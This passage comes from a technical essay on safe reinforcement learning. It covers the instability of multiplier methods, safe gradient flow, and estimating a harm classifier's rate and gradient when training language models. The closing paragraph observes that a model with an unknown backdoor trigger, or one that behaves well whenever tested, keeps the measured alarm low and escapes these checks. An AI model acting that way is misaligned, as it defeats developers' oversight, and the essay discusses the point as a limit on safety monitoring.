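Instability is still a problem for multiplier methods. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports oscillating costs and unsafe fractions for two of them on a vehicle-control task, though with only one random seed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the instability widely recognised and finds it worse when a network learns a separate multiplier for each situation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, which estimates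 and cancels disturbances, and proves that the earlier update rules are special cases of it.

Safe gradient flow, by contrast, acts before a violation occurs. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) estimate the cost and its gradient from trial episodes, then solve a small optimisation problem for each update. They prove that, with enough episodes, an update keeps a safe policy safe with at least a chosen probability. They demonstrate the method on a simple navigation task. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) adapts it to data collected under other policies.

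### An alarm for language models

All these methods depend on the alarm. A multiplier needs the alarm's value at each update, and safe gradient flow and log barriers also need its gradient. A certificate needs a failure set that a computer can compare with a whole box of settings.

As of 2026, language model developers can compute an alarm for harm that a classifier recognises. Lee and colleagues scored 256 outputs at each step, which is enough to track a harm rate of 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 outputs per step, nearly twelve times as many as the run produced.

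The gradient is harder to get. An answer is text, so the classifier's verdict has no slope that leads back to the model's parameters. Developers can use an identity from reinforcement learning instead:

∇a(Q) = average of (1 if the answer is harmful, otherwise 0) × ∇ log P(answer)

In this form, only harmful answers contribute to the estimate. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, a sample of 3,000 gives about three from which to estimate the direction. Lam and Meesena's third theorem addresses this situation. A developer could use attack prompts that provoke harm instead of importance sampling, but would have to know how often such prompts occur in real use to reweight them correctly.

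The gradient, where it is available, can reveal dangers that don't show in the outputs. The earlier two-weight model with weights (10, 0.1) crossed its output limit of 1.5 after one training step. If the alarm is the output itself, its gradient has a length of 10 before that step, compared with 1.4 for the robust model with the same outputs. Safe gradient flow with c = 5 and the same step size would have stopped at an output of 1.25.

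This works only because the alarm covers the input on which the failure appears. Steering with a judge like the one Lee and colleagues used would push a run away only from the harm that the judge detects. If a model has a backdoor with an unknown trigger, or behaves well whenever developers test it, the measured alarm stays low inside the failure set, so none of these methods can detect the boundary that the run should not cross.
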